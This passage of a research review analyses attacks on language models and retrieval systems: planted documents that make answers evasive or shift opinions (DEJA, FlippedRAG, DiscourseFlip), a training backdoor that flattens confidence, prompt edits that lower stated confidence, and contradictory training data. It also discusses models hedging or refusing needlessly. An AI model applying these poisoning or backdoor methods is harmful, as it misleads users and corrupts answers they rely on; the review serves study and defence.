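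The attack still caused soft failures on more than two-thirds of the questions in every version. An attacker who wrote one suitable document and never revised it would have done almost as well against this model, so an effective attack takes less work than the full search.

Another of their tests removed both the question and the hook. The retriever then placed the document among its top five results for only 68.5 per cent of questions, but 82 per cent of the replies were soft or hard failures, so the document can't have been in the top five for all of them. It may sometimes have taken the sixth slot, or some replies may have scored poorly for unrelated reasons. The researchers don't report a second clean run, so it isn't clear how many questions that first scored 4.0 or more would have fallen below 4.0 without an attack.

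### Transfer to other models

DEJA transferred to commercial models much better than the original blockers did. Zhang and colleagues developed documents on Llama-2-7B and tested them unchanged on other models. The documents caused soft failures in 67.03 per cent of replies from GPT-4.1 mini, 71.43 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47.25 per cent from Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attacker could therefore prepare a document on a free model without alerting the operator of the target system.

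Documents developed on a stronger model didn't always transfer better to other models. Those developed on Gemini 2.5 Flash worked 94.03 per cent of the time on that model, but only 44.78 per cent on GPT-4.1 mini and 34.33 per cent on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They may have exploited behaviour specific to Gemini.

The researchers also tested three small, more recently trained models. Llama-3-8B was about as vulnerable as the Llama 2 models, with soft-failure rates of 83.58 per cent on Natural Questions and 78.85 per cent on HotpotQA. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B were more resistant, with rates of about 53 per cent on Natural Questions and 41 to 44 per cent on HotpotQA. The attack still worked on all three models, but at rates below the headline figure of 92 per cent.

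None of these models is close to the leading systems of late 2026. TabooRAG's results with GPT-5.2 show that a more capable model can still be vulnerable to a planted document. But TabooRAG causes refusals, so its results don't show how often GPT-5.2 would give an evasive answer under DEJA.

### Defence tests

The perplexity filter that caught the original blockers was much less useful against DEJA, whose documents are ordinary prose. On Natural Questions, a randomly chosen attack document had a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean passage 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The figure was 76 per cent on HotpotQA but only 20 per cent on FiQA, because the attack documents there read more smoothly than the genuine financial texts. A filter could reject unusually smooth text instead, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it would also reject well-written passages.

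Rewording the questions helped little, cutting the soft-failure rate on Natural Questions from 96.74 to 91.30 per cent. The original blockers had jammed no more than 16 per cent of reworded questions. Retrieving more passages had also weakened the original blockers, but it didn't help here. Mistral-7B became slightly more vulnerable as the number of passages rose from four to ten, even though each system received only one planted document.

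Zhang and colleagues also tried three defences that examine meaning. Self-RAG uses a model trained to assess the passages it retrieves and its own answers. Chain-of-Verification makes the system check and revise its answer, and citation checking tests whether the cited evidence supports the answer. They emphasise that soft-failure rates remained high, but a lower rate isn't necessarily an improvement if the system refuses instead. The table therefore shows the share of replies that scored above 3.5, calculated by subtracting the rates of both kinds of failure from 100%.

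| Defence | Natural Questions | FiQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 5% | 14% |
| Self-RAG | 24% | 8% | 15% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 37% | 23% | 34% |
| Citation checking | 14% | 7% | 13% |

On HotpotQA, Self-RAG cut soft failures from 82 to 60 per cent, but hard failures rose from 4 to 25 per cent, so the share of useful answers hardly changed. Chain-of-Verification did better, recovering about a quarter of the answers that the attack would have spoiled. Citation checking had almost no effect, perhaps because an evasive reply can accurately cite the planted document as evidence that the sources disagree.

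### How reliable the figures are

The main models, Llama 2 and this version of Mistral-7B, are small and old, dating from 2023. The question sets are also small. Zhang and colleagues began with 100 questions per set and excluded between 5 and 33, depending on the model and retriever. The headline result on Natural Questions covers 69 questions, so it could shift by about six points either way depending on which questions were chosen. Repeating the test three times doesn't reduce that error, because each run used the same questions.

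Two of the baselines, jamming and PoisonedRAG, were built for other purposes. The researchers adapted both to cause soft failures but acknowledge that the comparison may not reflect what these methods can do. The adapted PoisonedRAG was essentially a single evasive text written by a language model, with no search. Its 65 per cent on Natural Questions may be more worrying than DEJA's 92 per cent, because the attack takes so little effort.

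The jamming figures also don't match the paper's statement that every attack was tested on the same filtered questions. Rates of 39.00 and 26.67 per cent over three runs fit totals of 300 replies, not the 207 and 234 that the filtered sets would give, so the jamming results seem to include questions that weren't used to test the other attacks. This doesn't overturn the comparison, because even if every soft failure came from the filtered questions, jamming's rates would rise only to about 57 and 34 per cent.

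A more serious concern is that DEJA uses the same score, given by GPT-4.1 mini, to guide its search and to measure its success. The search could therefore find replies that this judge rates poorly but other readers would find useful. The other attacks, except jamming, could not adapt to the judge.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by having four models judge replies to Natural Questions items. GPT-4.1 mini labelled 90.94 per cent of them soft failures, Qwen3-235B 89.37 per cent, Llama-3-70B 83.70 per cent and GPT-4.1 80.80 per cent. GPT-4.1 mini, the judge used in the search, gave the highest figure, as expected if the attack had adapted to it, but the gap of about ten points between the highest and lowest figures is too small for the choice of judge to explain the effect.

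Four graduate students also scored 50 replies from each question set. They found soft-failure rates of 96.5 per cent on Natural Questions, 94.5 on FiQA and 91.8 on HotpotQA, all within 2.5 points of the automatic judge's rates. The students also agreed well with each other. These results are good evidence that the judge applies the rubric much as people do.

The students' agreement with the judge is weaker evidence that the judge can tell a useful cautious answer from an evasive one. The judge had rated at least 90 per cent of the sampled replies as soft failures, so the students saw few good answers. They also used the judge's rubric, so their agreement can't show whether the rubric's cutoffs are in the right place. A reply that scores 3.5 counts as a failure and one that scores 3.6 doesn't, although a user might find them equally helpful.

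### The missing results by strategy

Zhang and colleagues don't report how often source inconsistency works on its own, which would be the most useful result for research on confusion attacks. They don't give each strategy's success rate or the number of questions that used it, so source inconsistency might account for most of DEJA's success or very little of it.

The test without a choice of strategy comes closest. Its soft-failure rate of 67.95 per cent suggests that an unsuitable strategy can still work fairly often. But the paper doesn't say what replaced the chosen strategy, so we can't attribute the figure to asserted conflict.

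Sorting the existing results by strategy would help, but it wouldn't allow a fair comparison, because DEJA chooses the strategy that best suits each question. Questions about disputed dates might tend to get source inconsistency, for example, while questions about financial choices get context-sensitivity. One strategy could then succeed more often because its questions were easier. A fair test would use every strategy on every question.

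Such a test should also control the hook, because a hook that hints at inconsistent records can prepare the model for the chosen strategy. If the hook hints at disagreement and the payload says the answer is subjective, the test no longer measures the effect of subjectivity framing alone.

### Whether safety training causes the hedging

Zhang and colleagues attribute soft failure to safety training. Developers train models to hedge or decline when they are uncertain, because a confident falsehood can do more harm than a cautious reply. On this account, DEJA triggers that trained behavior by creating the appearance of uncertainty.

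Shafran and colleagues compared three models of about 7 billion parameters using DecodingTrust, a benchmark of trustworthiness. Llama-2-7B ranked as the most trustworthy and least toxic, but it was also the easiest to jam. The comparison covers only three models, however, and the benchmark had tested a modified version of one of them. Rankings from two other safety benchmarks showed no clear relationship with resistance to jamming.

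Li and colleagues found more direct evidence in the internal activity of five open models. They identified a pattern that distinguishes requests a model refuses from those it accepts. TabooRAG's documents shifted the activity towards refusal in all five models, even though the questions were mostly harmless. The older attacks did so mainly in Llama-3-8B. TabooRAG therefore seems to activate the same mechanism that handles dangerous requests.

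Giving the systems a more security-focused prompt had a less consistent effect. TabooRAG's success rate on Natural Questions rose for four of the nine models and fell for the other five. With Llama-3-8B it rose from 61.6 to 81.0 per cent, but with Qwen3.5-35B it fell from 69.3 to 56.8 per cent.

All this concerns refusals, but hedging may have a simpler cause. When a document falsely claims that the record is unclear, a model may repeat the claim for the same reason it repeats a false name planted by PoisonedRAG, which makes no appeal to safety. In that case, the model hedges because it relies too heavily on the document, not because it is cautious.

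DEJA's experiments can't separate these explanations because they don't compare the same model with and without safety training. Yeh and Li's comparison of Gemma3-27B with and without instruction training comes closer, but that training covers much more than safety, and their documents contained no claims of uncertainty.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If safety training is responsible, developers could teach models to hedge only when the evidence is uncertain. If models trust documents too much, they need to check the claim that "the sources disagree" against the sources they have, as they should any other claim.

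## Contested questions and injected opinions

Sources usually do disagree on contested questions, such as whether schools should use corporal punishment. Informed people reach different answers because they value different things, so a neutral answer may be the best one available and doesn't show that an attack worked. The test for factual questions doesn't apply here because it starts from a firm, correct answer.

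A balanced reply and one made indecisive by an attack can look alike, but their content differs. A balanced reply gives the main arguments, who holds them and how much support each has, and it states the facts within the dispute firmly. For example, whether a state should allow corporal punishment in its schools is contested, but whether it currently does has a definite answer. A reply damaged by an attack might also call the law unclear, say only that opinions vary instead of giving the arguments, or give a fringe view the same weight as one that most specialists hold.

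Most experiments in this area label answers only as supporting, neutral or opposing, so they miss these differences. They study targeted poisoning, in which an attacker tries to move answers to one side. Their results still show how easily answers move into and out of neutral.

### FlippedRAG

*FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who takes existing documents that argue for the chosen side and adds a short string of words to each, so that the retriever ranks them above the others.

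The attacker can query the system and alter a few documents but can't see the retriever. They first ask many questions and get the system to repeat the passages it retrieved for each, which shows which passages the retriever ranks highly. They then train a substitute retriever to rank passages the same way and search for words that raise a document's rank in the substitute. The attack relies on these words also raising the document's rank in the real retriever.

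The researchers picked 30 topics at random from more than 80 on ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments for and against social and political proposals. Each topic had about 30 passages, all marked as supporting or opposing, in a corpus of about 500,000 documents. The attacker altered 3 to 10 documents per topic. Because the generator received only three passages, all three could come from altered documents.

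A judge model scored each answer as 0 (opposing), 1 (neutral) or 2 (supporting). An attack counted as a success if the answer moved at all towards the attacker's side, such as from opposing to neutral. The table gives the success rate in per cent, first when the attacker wanted support and then when they wanted opposition.

| Retriever | Llama 3 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 53 / 53 | 47 / 47 | 37 / 47 |
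| Co-Condenser | 43 / 33 | 37 / 37 | 37 / 33 |
| ANCE | 53 / 37 | 57 / 40 | 47 / 47 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 30 / 40 | 33 / 40 | 30 / 37 |

The average is 41 per cent. The paper's abstract reports an average "50% directional shift", which probably refers to the average change in score across four subject areas. That change was 0.50 points on a scale from 0 to 2, or a quarter of the scale. The results for Llama 3 with Contriever are also inconsistent. One table gives 53 per cent for the supporting direction and another gives 63, a difference of three answers across 30 topics.

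The answers that became neutral are the most interesting for research on confusion attacks, but the paper doesn't count them separately. In the supporting direction with Llama 3 and Contriever, 16 of the 30 answers moved towards the target, and the average change of 0.67 across all 30 totals 20 points. If no answer moved the other way, four went from opposing to supporting, and the other 12 moved one step, either from opposing to neutral or from neutral to supporting. The attack may therefore have made a fair number of answers neutral, made neutral answers one-sided, or both.

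Some answers moved away from the target. Chen and colleagues mention these cases without saying how many there were, but their figures imply at least two with Llama 3 and Co-Condenser. In that test, 13 answers moved towards support, which must have added at least 13 points, yet the total rose by only 9, so other answers must have lost at least 4. The researchers suggest that randomness in the model's replies played a small part.

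To measure that randomness, Chen and colleagues asked each question twice on the clean corpus. They scored the second answer as though an attack had come between the two, which gave success rates of 6.7 per cent for Llama 3 and Vicuna and 10 per cent for Mixtral. They point out that these rates are far below those under attack, but the measure counts changes in only one direction. Llama 3's total fell by about a point even though two answers rose, so at least two others must have fallen. At least 4 of the 30 answers, or 13 per cent, therefore changed without any attack. A study of wavering answers would have to subtract this background rate from its results, and two runs per topic are too few to estimate it well.

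One of the comparison attacks in *FlippedRAG* comes close to asserted conflict. The researchers added a fixed sentence to passages on the side the attacker opposed, saying that experts considered the claims unreliable. They did not try to improve retrieval. The attack moved 40 per cent of answers towards support when that was the goal, and 27 per cent towards opposition when that was the goal. A single sentence of doubt can evidently weaken the side it is attached to, but the results don't show whether the answers became neutral or adopted the other view.

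The attack also shifted people's opinions. Fifty-four participants used a question-answering service, half with the clean corpus and half with the altered one, then rated their support for three proposals from 1 to 7. Average support for medical aid in dying was 4.70 in the clean group and 2.66 in the altered group. The differences for genetically modified organisms (0.67 points) and corporate income tax (0.89 points) were smaller, but all three were statistically significant and in the attacker's intended direction.

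### DiscourseFlip

An attacker can also influence answers to related questions instead of the main one. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants people to believe in an AI stock-market bubble. The attacker influences answers about Microsoft's shares, returns on investment and the dot-com crash, rather than answers about whether there is a bubble.

The researchers chose 40 topics from politics, sport, entertainment and society, and had a language model expand each topic into related subjects, with one question per subject. This produced 5,843 questions, about 146 per topic. The attacker could add ten documents per topic. An automated agent mapped which questions were related or tended to retrieve the same passages, then wrote documents that each covered a cluster of questions. It tested its drafts on substitute models.

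With the BGE retriever and Llama 3.1 8B, the attack moved 27 per cent of answers towards support when that was the goal, and 33 per cent towards opposition when that was the goal. With the stronger Qwen3 retriever, the figures were 12 and 14 per cent. These rates probably overstate the danger to ordinary systems, because the test system's instructions told the model to treat the documents as absolute truth, and the paper's references point to versions of the generators that other developers had modified to stop them refusing.

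The results also give further evidence that opinions can change without an attack. When the researchers tried an adapted PoisonedRAG against the Qwen3 retriever, its documents reached the generator for only 0.8 per cent of questions, yet 4.5 per cent of Llama's answers moved towards the target. At least 3.7 per cent must therefore have moved without the model seeing any planted text. The average score hardly changed, so other answers presumably moved the opposite way. The temperature was zero, which should have removed most of the randomness in the replies, but the judge model may have labelled similar replies differently. Whatever the cause, up to about a third of the 12 per cent that DiscourseFlip moved with that retriever could have moved without the attack.

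Gong and colleagues then tested the attack on 81 college students, with Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James as topics. One group used a clean system and the other a manipulated one. Both groups asked four rounds of questions on each topic and rated their opinions before and after. In the manipulated group, about 52 per cent of students moved towards the attacker's side, and the average shift was 23 per cent of the scale for Biden and 24 per cent for James. Opinions in the clean group stayed largely stable. This before-and-after design is stronger than the one in *FlippedRAG*, which measured opinions only once.

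A third group used the manipulated system and had to judge whether its answers showed deliberate manipulation, and if so, of what.

| Topic | Named the real target | Blamed something else | Saw nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| LeBron James | 7% | 41% | 52% |

Gong and colleagues describe the manipulation as largely imperceptible, but about 74 per cent of the group suspected it in the answers related to Biden and 48 per cent in those related to James. Most of them did not identify its target. The suspicion is also hard to interpret, because no students did the same task with a clean system, and people asked to look for manipulation may well report some in ordinary answers.

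Gong and colleagues also tested a safeguard that instructs the model to stay neutral on a protected topic. DiscourseFlip kept about 60 per cent of its reach, because many of the related questions didn't trigger the safeguard. A rule that makes the model neutral whenever a topic looks controversial protects users from a planted opinion, but a confusion attack could exploit it to get non-committal answers by making a settled question look controversial.

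### When models leave a neutral position

FlippedRAG and DiscourseFlip change both what the retriever returns and what the generator reads. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) used no retriever and put the arguments directly in the prompt. The study used 30 historical, political and religious questions, such as whether the Great Schism between the eastern and western churches was a good event. Each question came with three to seven one-sentence arguments for the same side.

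The models received the arguments either as a block of text or as a dialogue in which the model appeared to have already agreed with each one. Some tests required a "yes" or "no" answer, and others required "I agree" or "I disagree". An answer counted as neutral if the model refused, gave both views or otherwise didn't choose.

Three of the five models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, were almost never neutral when asked directly. The arguments moved some of their answers straight from one side to the other. The table shows the percentage of neutral answers from the other two models. The last two columns come from a check in which Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones from a different class of question, such as historical arguments for a religious question.

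| Model and answer format | No arguments | Relevant, block | Relevant, dialogue | Unrelated, block | Unrelated, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, yes/no | 57 | 23 | 77 | 37 | 83 |
| gpt-oss-120b, agree/disagree | 33 | 27 | 17 | 17 | 47 |
| Mistral 7B, yes/no | 100 | 90 | 97 | 100 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B, agree/disagree | 30 | 20 | 80 | 33 | 70 |

One-sided arguments can move a model away from a neutral answer. When the prompt included the relevant arguments as a block, gpt-oss-120b's "yes" answers rose from 13 to 60 per cent. In the printed example of that prompt, the conclusion also appears before the question, which may explain part of the rise.

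The same arguments can also make a model's answers neutral. In the dialogue format, Mistral 7B went from disagreeing to neutral on half of all the questions. The evidence here was entirely one-sided, so text that contradicts what a model would otherwise say can be enough to increase neutral answers, even without opposing evidence.

Cisneros-Velarde concludes that models adopt the argued side because of the content of the arguments, since unrelated arguments generally produced less agreement. That seems right for agreement but not for neutrality, where the format of the prompt seems to have mattered more than the content. Unrelated arguments in dialogue form raised Mistral's neutral answers to 70 per cent, almost as high as relevant ones did, and raised gpt-oss-120b's yes/no figure even higher.

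The study collected 50 replies to each question and used the majority answer, but it set the temperature to zero, so the repetition is a weak test of how much answers vary. The one-word answer formats also exclude the long, hedged replies that a RAG system might give.

### Opposing passages planted together

A limited search found no study that directly tested whether answers become vague or inconsistent when an attacker plants opposing passages together on a contested question. Two studies come close, in different ways.

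In the older study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", in both orders, and recorded how often the models sided with each. According to Cisneros-Velarde, they found that models generally favoured text that explicitly claimed to be relevant to the question, regardless of its citations or the quality of its information. Models from early 2024 are now old, and the study's measure doesn't show how fairly a model described the side it rejected. Still, the finding suggests that planting equal numbers of passages on each side may not produce a balanced answer, because the passages may not carry equal weight.

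In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted accurate but one-sided documents on 210 contested questions. These made up an average of about 19 per cent of the documents on each topic, and answers from all four models tested shifted in the intended direction. As a defence, the researchers then gave the generator a fixed mix of two supporting passages, two opposing and one neutral, with an instruction to avoid bias. This moved the average stance 0.11 to 0.35 points closer to zero on a scale from −1 to +1.

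So when the evidence is evenly mixed, answers don't lean strongly to one side on average, at least with that instruction. But the average doesn't show whether individual answers were balanced. The score would be zero if all 210 answers were neutral, but also if 105 firmly supported their proposals and 105 firmly opposed them. Yang, Dong and colleagues also exclude refusals from the score, which is sensible for measuring stance but would hide any indecision expressed by refusing to answer.

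These results tentatively suggest that if the system already gives a balanced answer, planting passages on both sides would do little to make it more neutral. It could still make the answer worse by replacing specific, well-sourced arguments with vague ones, and the answer's stance label would stay the same.

If the clean answer takes a side because most of the passages do, an attacker who wants a neutral answer should plant passages only for the weaker side. Suppose the generator receives four passages in favour and one against. Adding three against would make the count four to four, while adding three to each side would make it seven to four. Planting both sides makes more sense when the planted passages can displace the originals. If the generator receives only four passages and the attacker supplies all of them, two for and two against, the split is even whatever the rest of the corpus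 contains. This seems feasible when the generator receives few passages, since Chen and colleagues report that three altered documents can usually fill all three places in their system.

The effect of an even split probably depends on the model. A model that often gives neutral answers, such as gpt-oss-120b, might describe both sides. A model that nearly always chooses a side, such as Llama 3.3 70B, might keep the view it learned in training, or it might waver, choosing differently when the order of the passages changes. These studies are not enough to predict such wavering because none repeated the same mixed evidence enough times at a temperature above zero.

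They also cannot predict how often an attack would turn a fairly balanced answer into an indecisive one. Measuring that would require the clean and neutral controls already described, and readers or a judge model would have to check whether each reply still gave the main arguments, their relative support and the settled facts. Relative support and settled facts matter most when the original four-to-one split reflects a real difference in expert support, because an even-handed answer would then be misleading. Campaigns that spread doubt among people have sought the same result.

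## Attacks aimed at a model's confidence

An attacker can change a model's confidence in an answer without changing the answer itself. Some systems use that confidence to decide whether to show an answer, attach a warning or pass the question to a person. If an attack lowers the confidence, users may distrust a correct answer or never see it. Researchers have shifted a model's confidence by tampering with its training, the wording of its prompt, and the user's question before it reaches the model.

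### A trigger that raises uncertainty

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, gave four models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker must be able to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on a dataset they choose. When the trigger is present, the model has low confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions, but its top answer stays the same.

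The training balances two losses, which are numbers that training tries to reduce. The first, cross-entropy, rewards the model for giving the answers it gave before the attack. The second applies only to questions with the trigger. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the uniform distribution *U*, which gives every option the same probability, and the model's own distribution *P*:

*D*(*U* ‖ *P*) = Σ *U*(*i*) ln [*U*(*i*) / *P*(*i*)]

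The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the model concentrates probability on one option. The following figures illustrate this with four options and are not results from the paper.

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Flattened | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.38 | 0.002 |

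Reducing the KL loss moves the model from the first row towards the second. A perfectly flat distribution would have no top answer, so the cross-entropy loss is needed to keep A slightly ahead.

At a temperature of zero, the model answers A in both rows, so an accuracy test would not detect the change. At a temperature of 1, two runs would give different answers 27 per cent of the time with the peaked distribution and 75 per cent with the flattened one. An attack that changes only the model's uncertainty could therefore make a system's answers less consistent if it samples them.

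Zeng and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 questions and tested them on a held-out dataset. The trigger was a short string of text, a small change to the phrase that introduces the answer, or the prompt rewritten in Shakespearean English. With the text string, the attack succeeded on every question for Qwen2-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and on 97.2 per cent for Yi-34B.

"Success" here means only that uncertainty rose. The researchers checked whether the entropy increased and whether the conformal prediction set, the group of options the model can't rule out, grew. They reported the lower of the two rates. A rate of 100 per cent therefore means at least one more option became plausible on every question, but it doesn't measure how flat the distribution became.

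The backdoor also worked well with other prompts and subjects, except in Mistral. With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, Mistral's rate fell to 76.8 per cent, while the others stayed at 100. On questions based on American medical licensing exams, Mistral's rate was 57.2 per cent, while the other three models' rates remained high.

The researchers tried three defences, all on Mistral. Fine-tuning the model on another 2,000 clean questions made no difference. ONION, a filter that deletes words that make a text less predictable, cut the attack's success rate only to 98 per cent. Removing the 20 per cent of parameters closest to zero cut the rate to 76.8 per cent.

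These models are small and old, but the attack relies on control over training rather than a weakness specific to them. Someone who distributes altered versions of a newer open model would have the same control, but an outsider who can only add documents to a RAG system would not.

### Lowering the confidence a model reports

Developers can't see the probabilities of many commercial models, so they ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tests attacks meant to lower this percentage with small changes to the prompt that largely preserve its meaning.

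Their targeted attacks delete each word in turn to find which ones affect the model's stated confidence most, then replace those words with synonyms or misspellings. A cruder attack randomly replaces, swaps or deletes words and keeps the changes that lower the confidence. The main tests used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 with 200 questions from each of three datasets, and a smaller set used two stronger models. The table shows the results of altering the user's question.

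| Attack | Model | Average fall in confidence (points) | Questions where it fell | Average fall on those (points) | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted synonyms | Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 | 5.8 | 29% | 18.5 | 22% |
| Random word edits | Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 | 43% | 17.6 | 42% |
| Random word edits | Llama 3 70B | 4.7 | 33% | 13.2 | 27% |
| Random word edits | GPT-4o | 4.8 | 38% | 11.1 | 13% |

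The average falls are small because most questions were unaffected. Where an attack worked on the two main models, it typically lowered a confidence of 90 per cent to the low 70s, which could change a user's decision. But the attacks also changed many answers. On the main models, random word edits changed 74 per cent of the answers that were originally wrong.

The paper's introduction mentions answer changes of "up to 100%" among questions the model had answered correctly. At least one result behind that figure rests on very little data. For Llama 3 8B reasoning step by step on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the published percentages are consistent with only seven correct answers out of 200.

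The better evidence that confidence and answers can change separately comes from adding text to the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. With Llama 3 8B, a random selection of words related to uncertainty changed 45 per cent of the correct answers but lowered average confidence by only 0.3 points, partly because increases and decreases in confidence cancelled out. With GPT-3.5, a more natural passage found by automated search lowered average confidence by 6.7 points but changed only 6.5 per cent of the correct answers.

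Obadinma and Zhu found that the largest changes in confidence occurred when the answer changed. But when they designed attacks to manipulate confidence alone, the models' vulnerability didn't depend strongly on whether the answer changed.

The way a developer asks for confidence also matters. When Llama 3 8B gave just an answer and a percentage on TruthfulQA, its average confidence was 87 per cent, and targeted synonyms lowered it on 7 per cent of questions. When the model also had to rate each step of its reasoning, its average confidence was 61 per cent, and the same attack lowered it on 43 per cent of questions. Confidence is easier to lower with a method that produces less confident answers, even though such a method may look more honest.

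Stated confidence can also stay high when it should fall. The researchers deleted the most important words from each question one by one. The answers changed more often as more words were removed, but average confidence moved by less than 15 points even when most of the words were gone. A confusion attack could similarly make a model's answers inconsistent without affecting the confidence it reports.

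Instructing the models to change their confidence had a much larger effect than deleting words. A planted document that urges caution might therefore lower stated confidence more than one that contradicts the facts, but the study altered prompts directly and didn't test retrieved documents.

Paraphrasing, used as a defence, also changed the stated confidence on 34 to 92 per cent of clean prompts, depending on the dataset and the way of asking. An operator who sees confidence change after a paraphrase therefore can't tell whether the prompt was attacked. Filters that look for unnatural text or known attacks missed most of the altered prompts.

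### Questions altered on the way to the model

A browser extension or a compromised server could alter a question after the user sends it. *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with χmera, a set of three attacks on models answering from memory. The first tells the model to answer wrongly. The second adds a false statement about the subject, such as one that credits somebody else with a scientist's Nobel Prize. The third adds a statement taken from an unrelated question.

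The researchers used three question sets and tested each of seven models only on questions it had answered correctly without an attack. On average, the instruction to answer wrongly succeeded 55.3 per cent of the time, the false statement 42.9 per cent and the unrelated statement 26.3 per cent.

The table shows the results for Natural Questions. Each cell under an attack gives the remaining accuracy, then the perplexity of the reply. Perplexity is 1 when the model assigns a probability of 1 to every token it writes, and rises with uncertainty.

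| Model | Perplexity without attack | Told to answer wrongly | False statement | Unrelated statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.09 | 56% / 1.54 | 80% / 1.11 | 76% / 1.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.10 | 9% / 1.44 | 72% / 1.08 | 79% / 1.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.08 | 38% / 1.45 | 78% / 1.10 | 57% / 1.19 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1.19 | 57% / 1.85 | 54% / 1.23 | 79% / 1.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.19 | 47% / 1.66 | 42% / 1.16 | 74% / 1.21 |
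| Llama 2 13B | 1.10 | 13% / 1.36 | 30% / 1.12 | 55% / 1.16 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.15 | 44% / 1.46 | 29% / 1.12 | 66% / 1.22 |

The instruction to answer wrongly raised uncertainty greatly, probably because a question has many wrong answers and nothing in the prompt favours one of them. The false statement, which suggests a specific wrong answer, barely affected uncertainty. Phi-3.5-mini got 71 per cent of the questions wrong with the false statement, yet its uncertainty fell slightly. Across all three question sets, the false statement lowered perplexity in 5 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, left it unchanged in 2, and never raised it by more than 0.05.

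Fastowski and colleagues conclude that χmera attacks raise uncertainty. The instruction does so, as does the unrelated statement to a lesser extent, but the false statement does not do so reliably. The unrelated statement left perplexity higher than the false one did in all 21 combinations, although it caused fewer errors on average. Perplexity seems to depend more on how well the added text fits the question than on whether the text is true.

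The study probably missed some indecision. It counted a reply as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, so a reply that named two possible prizewinners would count if one of them was right. The researchers ran each prompt ten times, but they calculated uncertainty from the token probabilities in each reply, not from how often the replies disagreed.

They also tested whether they could use a model's uncertainty to warn users. For each model, they trained classifiers to distinguish attacked from unattacked questions using the entropy, perplexity and token probability of the reply. The average AUROC was 0.948 for the instruction, 0.867 for the false statement and 0.890 for the unrelated one. A classifier that had to detect all three attacks did worse, which matters because a real system wouldn't know which attack to expect.

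The score of 0.867 is surprisingly high given how little the false statement changed average uncertainty. The classifiers may have used patterns that don't show up in the averages. The researchers also generated artificial examples to balance the training data, and any that entered the test set would have made the task easier.

Even a good detector would produce many false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 questions have been altered, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags 10 per cent of the normal questions. It would raise 1,008 alarms, 999 of them false. Fastowski and colleagues warn that attackers could adapt their methods to avoid raising the model's uncertainty.

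A warning based on uncertainty also gives attackers a new target. A backdoor like the one Zeng and colleagues built would set off the warning on correct answers, and users might then ignore the answers or the warnings.

### Contradictory documents in training data

An attacker who puts contradictions into a model's training data doesn't need to control the training process or alter anybody's prompt. Whether this works like planting contradictory documents for retrieval depends partly on how retrieved contradictions affect the model's confidence. In the biomedical tests of *When Evidence Conflicts*, adding a false document to a correct one lowered every model's confidence, by an average of 4.8 percentage points when the false document came second and 6.0 when it came first. But adding a correct document in front of a false one made four models more confident.

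In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) directly tested the effect of contradictory training data. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 fictional people. For half of them, they added a second biography that differed in one detail, such as the university the person attended. They trained two copies of each of four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, one on all the biographies and the other on a set without the contradictory versions.

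The researchers then gave each copy a sentence to complete, such as one about where a person studied, and estimated its prediction at each layer, the successive stages of its calculation. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies became steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, the clean copy's entropy kept falling towards 0, while the other copy's rose towards 1. An even split between two universities would have an entropy of 1 if measured in bits, or 0.69 in nats. The other three models showed the same pattern.

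Contradictory training documents can make a model undecided even when its prompt contains no documents. The conditions favoured this result, because each person had exactly one biography per version and nothing else suggested which was true. When Pham and colleagues tried to switch the model from one answer to the other by altering its internal activity, they succeeded much less often with real facts than with invented ones, which suggests that models store conflicts about real facts less neatly.

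A model trained on equal numbers of true and false documents may not split its answers evenly. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes experiments in which each problem appeared twice in the training data, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct answer a share of 0.5, but models trained on contradictory data tend to favor the correct answer. This preference depended on how the errors arose. When the false answers followed a rule that the models could learn, the result ranged from 5 points above the expected level to 7 points below it. Consistent falsehoods may therefore weaken the preference for correct answers more than random errors do.

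The same paper points out a flaw in a common test, which compares the probability of the correct answer with that of one false answer. Suppose half the documents on a question are correct and the other half are split equally among four errors. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.125, so it passes the test whichever error is used. But half of its sampled answers would be wrong, and its entropy would be 1.39 nats, twice what it would be if the wrong documents all contained the same error. An attacker who wants inconsistent answers might therefore do better to plant several different falsehoods than to repeat one.

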